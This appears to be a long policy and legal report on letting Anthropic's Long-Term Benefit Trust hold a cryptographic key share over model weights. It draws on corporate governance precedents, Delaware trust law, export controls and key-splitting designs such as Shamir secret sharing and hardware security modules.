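OpenAI's 2025 restructuring apparently made it harder to dismiss the chief executive. New bylaws require the votes of two-thirds of the company's nonemployee directors, according to *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026), a summary of court documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit by the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks. Previously, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough. The newsletter is a weak source, so the claim is worth checking against the bylaws.

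*OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reports that David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY joined both boards in July. If nobody has left since, the company has eight voting nonemployee directors. Six of them would have to vote to dismiss Altman, so any three could block his dismissal.

The Foundation can get around this by replacing the company's directors first. Its own board appears to have eleven members: the same eight people, Altman, Kolter and Christiano. Suppose five of the eight want to dismiss Altman but are one vote short on the company's board. On the Foundation's board, they need only Kolter or Christiano to join them for a majority of six, assuming a simple majority is enough. They could then replace the other three on the company's board and dismiss him. Kolter and Christiano, who serve only on the Foundation's board, could therefore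 decide the outcome.

It is unclear whether the Foundation would ever do this. Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) described a repeat of 2023 as extremely unlikely because Altman had much tighter control of the nonprofit's board. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", since it had never imposed its values on the company. Kolter's testimony weakens that criticism on model releases but not on leadership. Nearly everyone on the Foundation's board also sits on the company's, and Vélez and Vince run companies that are important OpenAI customers. Even if the Foundation tried, it would face the same staff and investors who defeated the board in 2023.

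### Meta's Oversight Board Trust

Meta, then called Facebook, set up the Oversight Board Trust in 2019. Like the LTBT, it is a Delaware purpose trust, but its job is to pay for and administer the Oversight Board, whose members judge whether Meta was right to remove particular posts or leave them up. The trust owns no Meta stock and elects no Meta directors.

Meta appoints the trustees and funds the trust. It contributed $130 million at first and added $150 million in 2022. The trust is irrevocable, so Meta can't take back what it has paid in. The trustees can remove a Board member for breaking the code of conduct but not for deciding a case in a way Meta dislikes. Both protections would suit a keyholder well, but they don't make the Board fully independent, because the money eventually runs out and the trustees have to ask Meta for more.

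Meta has agreed to carry out the Board's decisions on individual posts unless doing so would break the law. It must consider the Board's policy recommendations and respond to them publicly, but it can reject them. In 2023, the Board ruled on a Facebook video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence. It ordered Meta to remove the video and recommended suspending his accounts for at least six months. Meta complied with the binding order to remove the video but rejected the recommendation to suspend the accounts.

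In May 2021 the Board also upheld Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump, but ruled that the company could not leave the penalty indefinite and gave it six months to decide on a new one. Facebook set a two-year suspension the next month. The ruling made Facebook follow its own rules but left the difficult choice of penalty to the company.

Meta makes its largest decisions without the Oversight Board. In January 2025 it ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. In April the Board criticised the changes as hasty, after they had taken effect. A keyholder could end up in a similar position, carefully reviewing small requests while the company makes its main decisions without it.

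The Board is also slow for a keyholder. It published its first expedited decisions, on two videos from the Israel–Hamas war, in December 2023, 12 days after announcing the cases. That is fast for a panel that has to weigh evidence and write reasons, but an engineer waiting to repair a security flaw may need an answer the same day.

### The Novo Nordisk Foundation

In 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation decisively used the same sort of power that the LTBT has. The foundation controls Novo Nordisk, the Danish company that makes Ozempic and Wegovy, through a holding company that has about 28% of the shares and 77% of the votes.

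Novo Nordisk had been losing ground to its American competitor Eli Lilly, and its share price had fallen sharply. In May 2025 the company announced that its chief executive would leave. Lars Rebien Sørensen, the foundation's chair and a former chief executive of the company, began attending board meetings as an observer. The foundation then asked for a much larger change to the board than the directors wanted. On October 21 the chair, Helge Lund, and six other directors announced that they would step down. Stockholders elected Sørensen as chair on November 14.

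Several things made this easier than opposing a founder. The foundation had enough votes to win any election, and its candidate for chair already knew the company well. The directors it pushed out were outside professionals, so employees had no reason to threaten to resign over their departure. Most importantly, the foundation wanted better commercial results, as most other stockholders did, even if some of them disliked its methods. The dispute was about how quickly the company should respond to competition. An AI company's trustees would be more likely to need their power for a decision that cost investors money.

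The outcome also left Sørensen chairing both the foundation and the company it oversees. If the foundation held a key share as a check on the company's leaders, he would be on both sides of any request to use it. Under Danish law, a government agency, the Danish Business Authority, provides some outside supervision of foundations of this type. The LTBT has no known equivalent.

The foundation had prepared by deciding what it wanted and having candidates ready, and it filled the seats at a single meeting. That preparation is the useful lesson for assessing the LTBT, which has been much slower to fill its seats.

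### The Patagonia Purpose Trust

In September 2022 Yvon Chouinard, the founder of the outdoor clothing company Patagonia, and his family gave away the company, then worth about $3 billion. The Patagonia Purpose Trust received all the voting stock, which is 2% of the total. The other 98%, which has no votes, went to the Holdfast Collective, a nonprofit that spends Patagonia's surplus profits, about $100 million a year at that time, on environmental causes.

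The trust approves Patagonia's board members and any change to its charter, so nobody can sell the company or abandon its mission without the trust's agreement. No outside investors hold shares they could use to press for either.

Nobody has publicly reported a case of the trust opposing Patagonia's management. This is unsurprising, because the family and its close advisers guide the trust, and the founder's wishes still largely match its purpose. The arrangement protects the mission well against a future buyer, but it doesn't show what the trustees would do if Chouinard himself wanted something they thought was wrong. The LTBT's record leaves much the same question open.

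### DeepMind's attempt to gain independence

DeepMind, a London AI company, tried to create a mission body after selling itself to Google in 2014 for a reported £400 million. As part of the deal, its founders asked for an ethics board to oversee the use of its technology. Hodson (2019) reported in *DeepMind and Google* that a separate agreement would put the ethics board in control of any AGI DeepMind created. Google never published the names of the board's members.

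DeepMind's founders also spent years negotiating for more independence. They wanted a legal structure like those nonprofits use, arguing that a single company should not control very powerful AI. *Google Unit DeepMind Tried—and Failed—to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (Olson, 2021) reported that the talks had ended without agreement and that DeepMind's leaders had informed staff in spring 2021. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group.

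DeepMind had little to bargain with. Google owned all of it, paid for its computing and covered losses of hundreds of millions of pounds a year. The founders could have resigned, but Google would have kept the technology.

The case is a warning that a company that already controls the weights has little reason to give up part of that control later, however sincerely its leaders discuss the idea. Anyone who wants a trust to hold a key share should get binding terms while the company still needs something, such as investment, a government contract or permission to build a data centre. A promise to agree on the details once a model becomes dangerous is worth much less.

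### Research on Danish foundations

Denmark is the best place to study foundation ownership because it has more than a thousand industrial foundations, which own or control businesses. They include the controlling owners of Carlsberg, Maersk and Novo Nordisk. Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School has led much of the research on them.

Thomsen, Poulsen, Børsting and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial foundations as long-term owners*, compared foundation-owned Danish companies with others. The foundation-owned companies had more stable ownership, replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer. Advocates of foundation ownership often cite 40-year survival rates of about 60% for foundation-owned companies and about 10% for others.

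These results answer the objection that a company without ordinary owners will soon fail, but they are weak evidence that a foundation would refuse a founder. Suppose 100 foundations each control a company for 40 years. At 95 of the companies, the founder never asks for anything the foundation opposes, and at the other five, the foundation gives way every time. All 100 companies might survive even though no foundation ever refused its founder.

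Ownership is also stable partly because many foundations' charters prevent them from selling the company, so they remain owners whether or not they supervise it well. Founders also tend to give foundations companies that are already successful, which would probably have lasted longer than average anyway. Replacing managers less often could equally reflect patience or an unwillingness to confront them.

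*Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2013) examined 113 foundation-owned Danish companies from 2003 to 2008. Companies performed better when they had more "managerial distance", which is roughly how separate the foundation's board is from the company's management. This is a correlation with financial results, so it doesn't show that distance makes a foundation more willing to defend its mission under pressure. But it gives some reason to worry about boards that overlap as much as OpenAI's do, and about trustees who go on to work for the company.

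### The cases side by side

The table also includes the LTBT for comparison. "Override" covers any way of getting around the body's decisions, even without changing its rules.

| Body | Who appoints its members | Where its money comes from | Who can override it | How it has used its power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's nonprofit board, 2023 | Its own directors | Donors and OpenAI's business | Nobody on paper; staff and investors in practice | Dismissed Altman, then took him back |
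| OpenAI Foundation, since 2025 | Its own directors | Its stake in OpenAI | Stockholders can remove some company directors | Its safety committee formally requested two model delays, on unknown dates |
| Oversight Board Trust | Meta | Meta, several years in advance | Meta, on everything except individual posts | The Board it funds overrules Meta on posts |
| Novo Nordisk Foundation | Mostly its own board | Its investments, mainly Novo Nordisk | No stockholder; a state agency supervises it | Forced out most of the company's board in 2025 |
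| Patagonia Purpose Trust | The Chouinard family and advisers, at least at first | Not public | Nobody known | No known use against management |
| DeepMind's ethics board | Not public | Google | Google, as sole owner | No known use |
| LTBT | Its own trustees, after consulting Anthropic | Anthropic provides resources; any fees need checking | Apparently the founders and employees together | Elected directors; no known use against the founders |

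## Establish the legal authority for a trust to hold a key

A Delaware purpose trust can probably hold a key share and refuse to use it, if its trust agreement gives the trustees that power. Anthropic can probably also bind itself to accept a refusal, because the LTBT is a stockholder and Delaware changed its corporate law in 2024 to allow this kind of veto. No known court decision concerns a trust that holds a cryptographic key, so both conclusions are inferences from more general rules.

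### Can a purpose trust hold a key share?

Traditional common law requires a non-charitable trust to have an identifiable beneficiary. Delaware dropped that requirement in its purpose trust statute, 12 Del. C. § 3556, which accepts any declared purpose that is "not impossible of attainment". People use these trusts to maintain a car collection, a piece of land or a cryogenically preserved person, and increasingly to keep a business under the same stewardship, according to Morris Nichols' *Delaware Trust Act 2025 Legislative Update* (2025). Guarding a key share would not be unusual by comparison.

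The LTBT's purpose is also compatible with holding a key, since stopping secret or reckless use of the weights fits well with responsible AI development. But a purpose only limits how trustees may use the powers they already have. Anthropic has denied that the trustees have any authority over daily management, so someone could argue that they have no power to approve or refuse requests to unlock a model. Expressly granting them that power in the trust agreement would resolve the question.

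Giving the trust the power to hold a key share would probably count as a material change to the trust. Under the 2023 rules that Morley and colleagues described, stockholders have had to approve such changes since November 2024. If similar rules still apply, the founders, with 50.1% of the vote, would probably decide whether the trust gets a key share.

The statute also restricts trust property to its intended use. This would stop trustees from using a key share to bargain for, say, an extra board seat. But a key share is a string of numbers, and courts don't always treat information as property. A drafter can avoid the question by having the trust own the physical device that stores the share and stating the intended use of both.

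The LTBT is a common law trust. Unlike a corporation, it is not a separate legal person, so the trustees would legally hold the key share together. When a trustee left, the others would keep the legal rights to the share, but the departing trustee might still have a copy of it. The agreement should state whether the trust's administrative trustee in Delaware has any access to the share.

### Who can sue the trustees

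Only Anthropic and its larger long-term stockholders are known to have the right to sue the LTBT's trustees, and they have little reason to sue trustees who approve every request without reading it.

Delaware law allows a better arrangement. The Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 103*, which became law in August 2025 and covers existing trusts, calls a person appointed to enforce a purpose trust an "enforcer." The trust agreement can name the enforcer and give that person the exclusive right to sue. An older provision in the General Assembly's *Chapter 89* lets the settlor, whoever created the trust, sue as well or designate others to do so. Anthropic is presumably the LTBT's settlor.

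For decisions about a key, the agreement could name an outside enforcer, such as a retired judge or a university's law faculty, with the power to challenge both reckless approvals and unreasonable refusals. Anthropic could keep a narrower right to sue over missed deadlines and dishonesty. By default, the statute makes enforcers fiduciaries, meaning they have a legal duty to act faithfully in their role, and exposes them to many of the same claims as trustees. The enforcer would therefore need an independent budget.

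Unless the trust agreement says otherwise, someone with an interest in the trust's purpose can ask Delaware's Court of Chancery to appoint or remove an enforcer. A "general public interest" is not enough. Because the LTBT's purpose is humanity's long-term benefit, this requirement probably excludes almost everyone. An Anthropic engineer whom the company had ordered to do dangerous work might have a stronger case, but nobody is known to have tested that argument.

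The judge would probably defer to the trustees. When a trust agreement doesn't limit a trustee's discretion, Morris Nichols writes, a Delaware court should step in only if the trustee acted dishonestly or from an improper motive, not because the decision was unreasonable. Broad discretion would therefore protect a careless approval as well as an unpopular refusal. The trust agreement could give the trustees broad discretion to refuse but require them to follow set steps, such as getting a technical review, before they approve.

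### Can a company give a stockholder a veto?

Under 8 Del. C. § 141(a), a corporation's board manages its business or directs those who do, except where the corporate statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. Anthropic's weights are its main asset, so a trust that can keep them locked has a lot of influence over the business. A stockholder who lost money after the trust refused to unlock them could argue that the board had unlawfully given away its authority to manage the company.

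The leading case on that argument concerned Moelis & Company, an investment bank. In 2014 it signed an agreement that required it to get advance approval from its founder, Ken Moelis, for most important company decisions. A pension fund that owned stock in the company sued in 2023. In February 2024, Vice Chancellor Travis Laster of the Court of Chancery held that the approval rights broke § 141(a). He distinguished commercial contracts, which limit a board as a side effect of ordinary business, from contracts about how the company is governed, and he placed the Moelis agreement in the second group. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The "Section 122 Revolution" and What to Do About It* summarises the ruling as finding that the agreement limited the directors' freedom to decide in a "very substantial way".

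If a company hires a firm to store a key share, their contract is probably commercial. A trust that can refuse the company's requests looks much more like a participant in governance, so a contract giving the LTBT a broad veto over the weights might well have been invalid under the 2024 ruling.

Lawyers objected loudly to the ruling because many companies had similar agreements, and the legislature acted within months. The Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 313* added § 122(18) to the corporate statute, effective August 1, 2024. Despite § 141(a), the new subsection lets a company promise by contract to get a current or future stockholder's consent before taking specified actions. The board decides the minimum benefit the company must receive in return. Harvard law professor Bebchuk (2024) warned before the vote that the change would let boards and stockholders opt out of the governance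 arrangements in a company's charter.

Section 122(18) is very helpful for an arrangement with the LTBT because the trust is a stockholder through its Class T stock. An outside institute that owned no stock could not use the provision unless Anthropic sold it a share or agreed to sell it one. The LTBT's contract should say what happens if the trust loses its Class T stock, because it isn't clear that the veto would survive.

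Drafters should avoid calling the trust Anthropic's agent. The same bill kept § 141(a) in force for contracts that empower an agent to act on the company's behalf. If the trust released its key share as Anthropic's agent, an opponent could argue that the board must remain free to overrule it. It is safer to describe the trust as a stockholder giving or refusing consent, because a stockholder does so on its own behalf.

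Under the statute, a company also doesn't have to honour a contract term that conflicts with its charter. Suppose Anthropic promises the trust a veto by contract, and the board and founders later amend the charter so that executives may unlock any model without outside consent. The veto would probably become unenforceable even though the trust never agreed to give it up. The contract could forbid such an amendment, but that promise might fail for the same reason. It would be better to put the trust's basic right in the charter from the start.

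### The Moelis appeal

On January 20, 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the 2024 decision because the pension fund had sued too late. The founder, Ken Moelis, therefore kept his contractual approval rights. But according to Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Ruling in Moelis* (2026), the court did not decide whether those rights were valid, and it avoided ruling on the substance of § 122(18).

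The court's reasoning still helps a trust. It depended on the distinction between void acts, which can never be made valid, and voidable ones, which the company can later ratify and a court may leave in place if the challenge comes after a long delay. O'Connell and Lagoumis (2026), in *Moelis & Co. v. W. Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund*, explain that the test is whether the company could have lawfully reached the same result some other way. It could have done so by amending its charter, so the approval rights were at most voidable.

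It seems fairly safe to infer that if a charter can lawfully give a founder a say over most company decisions, it can also give a trust a say over access to model weights.

The ruling also suggests that a key contract would be most vulnerable in its first three years. The court counted from the date the company signed the agreement and used a three-year limit as its guide, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Supreme Court reverses controversial Moelis decision*. Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court reverses Moelis holding claims regarding stockholder agreement are time-barred* (2026) predicts that the decision will make such challenges harder in practice. A stockholder who wanted to attack the LTBT's veto as invalid from the outset would probably have to sue within that period, though anyone could still sue later over how the trustees had used it.

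### Charter, contract or board policy

Anthropic could establish the trust's right to hold a key in its charter, in a contract or in a board policy. The times in the table are estimates for a listed company.

| Instrument | Who can revoke it | How fast | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter provision, written as a right of the Class T stock | The board and stockholders, with the trust's consent | About three weeks to several months | The full text, on file with Delaware |
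| Contract with the trust | Anthropic and the trust together, and perhaps a supermajority of stockholders | The same day, if both agree | Usually the text if the contract is material, sometimes with parts blacked out |
| Board policy | A majority of the board | A day or two | Nothing, unless Anthropic publishes it |

A board policy is the quickest legal basis to adopt and the weakest. If the chief executive still has a tie-breaking vote, it could be enough to repeal the policy while a Class T seat is vacant. A policy is good enough for a trial run and for details that change often, such as after-hours phone numbers.

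A contract lets the trust sue in its own name. Section 122(18) makes the company subject to the remedies available under the contract's governing law, which in Delaware can include an order to stop a breach. But a judge needs at least a few hours to hear an urgent request, and Anthropic could break the contract sooner if its engineers had kept an unlocked copy of the weights. A supermajority of stockholders might also be able to amend the contract without the trustees' consent, unless it excluded the 2023 failsafe.

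A charter provision is the hardest of the three to remove. It should attach the veto to the Class T stock, so the trust gets a separate class vote on any change that harms it. A general rule requiring careful custody of the weights would not clearly get that protection. The veto could go next to the model-transfer clause that loops described.

Anyone can read the charter, so it should not describe the security system. The strongest arrangement would put the trust's right to hold a key in the charter, each side's obligations in a contract, and daily procedures in a confidential policy that cannot reduce that right.

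### When trustees and directors disagree

The trustees' duty closely matches the balancing duty that Anthropic's S-1 describes for directors, because the trust's purpose copies the company's. Trustees and directors can still disagree when both honestly apply nearly the same test.

Suppose a competitor is about to sign a large customer, and Anthropic wants to load an unreleased model at a second data centre to make an offer first. The directors weigh the contract against the risks and vote yes. The trustees learn that the new site's monitoring won't be ready for ten days, and they refuse. If their veto is valid, they are entitled to block the plan even though the directors were entitled to approve it, and Anthropic has to wait, finish the monitoring or persuade the trustees.

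The directors would not breach their duties by obeying a valid veto, but they might decide that breaking the contract served the company better. Richards, Layton & Finger (2024), a Delaware law firm, points out that § 122(18) doesn't expressly allow individual directors to be parties to such agreements. The trust's claim would therefore be against Anthropic, and the directors would still vote according to their own judgment. The contract should expressly allow the trust to seek a court order, because compensation would be useless once someone had run or copied a dangerous model.

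The trustees' purpose includes the pursuit of profit, so the company could cite that purpose to challenge a costly refusal. The agreement should therefore state that safety and security come first in any decision about the key, a rule similar to the one OpenAI Group has for its directors.

Ordinary investors may find it easier to sue the directors than the trustees. Under Delaware's public benefit corporation law, stockholders of a listed company can sue over how the directors balance competing interests if they own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the offering price, $2 million buys about 24,000 Anthropic shares. An investor who objects to a refusal might therefore sue the directors for agreeing to the veto.

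### Liability, indemnity and insurance

Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which is about $183 million a day. A refusal that cut revenue by a tenth for ten days would therefore cost the company about $183 million. Few people would accept a key share if they might have to pay for that loss.

Delaware law lets a trust agreement remove most of this risk. Under § 3303 of the trust code, which the Delaware General Assembly's *HB 412* (2020) reproduces, the agreement can "expand, restrict, eliminate, or otherwise vary" general trust law, including the rules on liability. The main exception is wilful misconduct, which the code defines narrowly as intentional wrongdoing. A trustee who deliberately refuses a request because she believes it is dangerous does not meet that definition.

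The statute's standard protection for trustees may not be enough for the LTBT. According to Counsel Stack's *Delaware § 3586*, a trustee who relies in good faith on the written terms of a trust "is not liable to a beneficiary" for a resulting breach. The LTBT has no beneficiaries, and its most likely opponent in court is Anthropic. A court might extend the protection to claims by the company, but the agreement should do so expressly.

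The trustees could also face claims as controllers of the company. Since 2025, Delaware's corporate statute has treated a stockholder with the right to elect a majority of the board as a controlling stockholder, and has protected controlling stockholders from damages for carelessness alone. That protection should cover a mistaken decision about a key, but it would not cover a trustee who refused a request in order to help a competitor she hoped to work for.

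The trustees also need a way to pay their lawyers. Anthropic could promise to cover their legal costs (an indemnity), but that promise is worth less if Anthropic is the one suing them and can delay payment, so the company should put money into a separate account in advance. The trustees should also have their own insurance, because policies for company directors often exclude claims that the insured company brings against its own people. The insurer will want to know whether a claim could follow from a cyberattack or an act of war, since policies commonly exclude both.

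Someone outside the company who was harmed by a use the trustees approved might sue the trustees. She would have to persuade a court that they owed her a duty of care, which nobody has established for a keyholder. The insurance should cover that claim anyway.

### What a listed company has to disclose

A listed American company generally has four business days to report a material contract outside its ordinary business, or a material amendment or early termination of one. A veto over access to the weights would almost certainly be material to Anthropic's investors, so they would learn that it existed and, if the company ended it, that it had ended, but possibly only after the fact. The trust should ask for a longer public notice period before any amendment or termination takes effect.

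A company can usually black out details in a filed contract if they aren't material and the company keeps them private. Anthropic could probably conceal the keyholders' locations and the security procedures this way. The number of approvals needed would be harder to justify concealing, since an investor might reasonably want to know how easily two or three people could delay a product.

If the trustees' refusal blocked a launch that Anthropic had promised investors, the company might have to correct its forecasts. Until it did, the trustees would have inside information and could not legally trade on it or pass it to friends who might. They should therefore accept a written duty of confidentiality, with an exception for talking to their own lawyers and to regulators.

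### Export controls and security clearances

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to direct Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including those inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell users' nationalities, so it disabled both models for everyone (Hoefer, 2026, *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*). The government lifted the restrictions on June 30 after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

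The order's legal basis was disputed. Commerce relied on a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and on a rule about military intelligence, according to Mayer Brown (2026). A Harvard Law Review essay found the military intelligence rule an odd choice because it concerns users from a defined set of countries, such as Russia and China, while the order covered foreigners of every nationality. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the use of export law unprecedented because the order applied to merely using a model, while export laws normally govern transfers of technology. Since Commerce lifted the order after 18 days, courts may not rule on its validity for some time.

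A keyholder's nationality can suddenly matter. Under the same rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it. Mondaq's *AI company Anthropic suspends access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that this can apply to a company's foreign employees, contractors and affiliates. If the rules require a licence to give someone software, they also require a comparable one to give them a decryption key that the sender knows will unlock it.

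Nobody has settled how export controls apply to a split key. A single share reveals nothing about the weights, so giving one to a foreign trustee arguably exports nothing. Regulators might disagree if foreign keyholders together held enough shares to reconstruct the key. The technical briefing a trustee needs before making a decision may be a bigger problem than the share, because it could contain controlled information. The simplest choice is to appoint only US citizens or permanent residents, but that would exclude many good candidates and leave every keyholder subject to the same government. A trust that wants foreign keyholders should ask for a licence or a written ruling before it issues them shares.

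Trustees may also need security clearances. Anthropic might want to unlock a model because of a classified threat, and a trustee without a clearance could not see the evidence. If only one trustee had a clearance, she couldn't explain her decision to the others, so at least two would need clearances to discuss the evidence. The government grants and withdraws clearances with little review by the courts, so a trustee who loses hers should keep the power to refuse. A request that no trustee is allowed to evaluate should fail.

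### When a government orders a keyholder to act

A keyholder can easily follow an order to stop using a model, because she only has to withhold her share. An order to unlock a model is much harder to follow, and it might come as a subpoena, a search warrant or an injunction in a lawsuit between Anthropic and the trust. A trustee who disobeys a valid court order can face daily fines or jail until she complies.

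Someone who holds a key share for a trust probably couldn't use the constitutional right against self-incrimination to withhold it. American courts generally don't let people use that right to withhold records they keep for an organisation, and a key share looks similar. This is an inference from cases about documents.

The closest well-known dispute began in 2016, when the FBI obtained an order requiring Apple to help it unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple objected that it would have to write new software to defeat its own security. The government dropped its request after it found another way into the phone, so no higher court decided how far such orders can go. A keyholder would have a weaker argument than Apple, because she already has her share of the key and would only have to use it.

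An order from a government department is different from a court order, and the trustees may be able to challenge it before they comply. In an emergency, the government might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the president require companies to prioritize certain contracts. Whether that law could compel trustees to release a key share is untested. Some orders also bar recipients from discussing them, so a trustee might not be allowed to tell Anthropic or the other trustees that she had received one.

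The arrangement can promise that trustees will get independent legal advice, use every reasonable chance to appeal, and do no more than a court order requires. It shouldn't promise that they will defy the courts, because that would be unenforceable and would give the government a good reason to attack the whole structure. If a new law made the clauses about the key illegal, they should lapse without affecting the rest of the trust. Otherwise someone might ask the Court of Chancery to modify or end the trust. Justia's *2023 Delaware Code* (2023) shows that the trust agreement can limit that power.

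### The minimum clauses

A lawyer would need to turn the wording below into legal text and check it against the current charter and trust agreement.

The charter should include:

- **Consent.** Anthropic may not carry out the listed uses of its most capable models' weights without the trust's written consent. This right belongs to the Class T stock.
- **No back door.** Nobody may remove or weaken this right without the trust's consent, whether by amendment, merger, conversion, transfer of assets or any other means.

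The trust agreement should include:

- **Power.** The trustees may hold a key share, use it, refuse to use it, or set conditions on its use.
- **Intended use.** The share is for preventing unauthorised or seriously dangerous uses of the weights. The trustees may not use it to gain money, jobs or other concessions.
- **Priority.** When deciding on a request, the trustees must put safety and security ahead of profit.
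- **Enforcement.** Only the outside enforcer may challenge the merits of a decision. Anthropic may sue over dishonesty or a missed deadline.
- **Protection.** Trustees and the enforcer owe no damages to anyone with a right to enforce the trust for a decision made in good faith. A fund paid in advance covers their legal costs.

The contract between Anthropic and the trust should include:

- **Honest requests.** Anthropic must state who wants to use the weights, where, for how long and why. The trust's own experts may check these facts.
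- **Deadline.** The trustees must answer within a stated time. If they don't answer, the model stays locked, except for emergency repairs that both sides have defined beforehand.
- **No bypass.** Anthropic may not keep an unlocked copy outside the agreed system or change the system so that it no longer needs the trust's share.
- **Court orders.** Anyone who receives an order to use or surrender a share must tell the other side at once, unless the law forbids it, and must get independent legal advice before complying.
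- **Remedy.** The trust may ask a court to stop a breach immediately, without first proving how much money it has lost.
- **Public notice.** Anthropic must announce any change to these terms at least 90 days before it takes effect.

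## Design the key arrangement

A good arrangement would require approval from both the company and the trust before anyone copies a frontier model to a new place, retrains it or removes its safeguards. The trust's approval should require at least three of its five trustees, each using their own hardware token. The trustees should approve daily customer use in advance, and that permission should expire unless they renew it. The trust would have much less control if it held only one share in an ordinary 3-of-5 scheme, because three other keyholders could unlock the model without it.

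No public source describes an AI company giving an outside trust this kind of control. The closest working precedent is the key that secures the internet's address system. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the system, has relied on outside keyholders for this key since 2010.

### From an encrypted file to a running model

Engineers usually protect a large file with two keys. A data key encrypts the file, and a master key encrypts the data key. For model weights, the process would work like this:

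1. The company generates a random data key and encrypts the weights with it.
2. It generates a master key inside a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that can use a key without revealing it.
3. The module encrypts the data key with the master key. The company stores the result next to the encrypted weights and deletes the original data key.
4. An engineer who wants to use the weights submits a request that names the model, the machines, the purpose and an end date.
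5. If enough keyholders approve, the module decrypts the data key and sends it, freshly encrypted, to the named machines only.
6. Those machines decrypt the weights and load them into memory.

If someone tampers with the module, it can destroy the key inside it, as APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025) explains.

Using two keys makes it easier to change keyholders. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 2 terabytes, and the company may have copies at many sites. The data key is only 32 bytes, so when a keyholder leaves, the company can create a new master key and quickly re-encrypt the data key without re-encrypting the weights. It also has to destroy every old copy of the encrypted data key, because the old shares could still decrypt them.

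### Splitting the master key

The standard way to split a key is a method the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. It hides the key in a curve and gives each keyholder one point on it. Two points determine a straight line and three determine a parabola, so a scheme that needs three keyholders to recover the key uses a parabola.

Suppose the key is the number 11. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by 17, so 23 becomes 6. The computer that splits the key picks two random numbers, here 4 and 1, and uses them to make the curve 11 + 4x + x².

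| Keyholder (x) | 11 + 4x + x² | Share (remainder) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 16 |
| 2 | 23 | 6 |
| 3 | 32 | 15 |
| 4 | 43 | 9 |
| 5 | 56 | 5 |

Any three keyholders can recover the key by multiplying their shares by fixed numbers and adding the results. The fixed numbers depend only on which three people take part, and they aren't secret. Keyholders 1, 2 and 3 use 3, −3 and 1:

(3 × 16) − (3 × 6) + 15 = 45, which leaves a remainder of 11.

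Keyholders 1, 3 and 4 use 2, −2 and 1, and get the same answer:

(2 × 16) − (2 × 15) + 9 = 11.

Keyholders 1 and 2 can't recover the key alone. They can work out that it is 13 plus keyholder 3's share, but that share could be any number from 0 to 16, so all 17 possible keys remain equally likely. A real key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, far too many for them to find it by guessing.

Splitting the key into shares protects it only until the keyholders combine them. If they do this on an ordinary computer, whoever controls the computer can keep the whole key and use it again without asking them. The keyholders should therefore combine their shares only inside a hardware security module.

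For regular requests, an even better arrangement is to give each keyholder a personal signing key and have the module count signatures. Each signature approves one particular request, so permission to open a site in Ohio can't also unlock the model for retraining. The split key is then a backup in case the modules fail. The threshold arithmetic is the same for shares and signatures.

### Where the weights have to be decrypted

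AI chips need unencrypted weights to run a model at a practical speed. Cryptographers have ways to compute on encrypted numbers, but Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting*, judged them too slow for training large neural networks. The weights therefore have to be unencrypted somewhere, and whoever controls that place may be able to copy them.

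The most detailed public design for protecting that place is a draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). It sets out what a company would have to start building now to reach Security Level 5 by 2028 or 2029. That level, which is meant to withstand the most capable governments, is one of five that Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined for model weights in a 2024 report for the research organisation RAND. The report identified 38 distinct ways to attack the weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a co-author's company.

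In one design, encrypted weights enter the AI chip, which decrypts them internally and encrypts them again before anything leaves. Before it receives the data key, the chip proves its identity and what software it is running. This process, called remote attestation, lets a keyholder approve a use on specific machines with specific software.

Current chips don't fully support this. Thiergart and colleagues note that the protection on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depends partly on the server's main processor, and that manufacturers' security claims exclude physical attacks. An attacker could also combine several individually approved operations to extract data. The researchers warn that new hardware features take years to develop, so a trust negotiating today would have to accept weaker protection at first.

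Running a model on rented machines may give more people access to its weights. Commenters on the LessWrong post *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* disagreed about whether Anthropic's security commitments cover theft by executives at its cloud providers. A keyholder should ask for a list of every place the weights exist unencrypted and who controls the machines there.

Another option is to split the model itself and give each party part of the weights. Martic and colleagues found that the amount of training needed to rebuild a missing part depended more on which part was missing than on its size. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) proposes changing the pieces over time, so that pieces collected at different times don't fit together. These schemes suit several companies that want to run a model jointly. But a trust would have to operate part of a data centre and run its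 part of the model for every customer request, which is far beyond what five part-time trustees could do.

### What a trust's approval could control

A company should need its trust's approval for actions that are rare, dangerous and hard to reverse. In the table, "approved software" means software that both the company and the trust have signed.

| Action | What enforces the lock | When the trustees decide |
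|---|---|---|
| Exporting the weights | A full copy can leave only on an encrypted disk, and unlocking the disk needs the trust's approval | Each time |
| Opening a new serving site | The new machines can't get the data key until the trust approves them | Each site |
| Fine-tuning (further training) | Training machines get the data key only for an approved run or programme | Each large run; small runs as a group |
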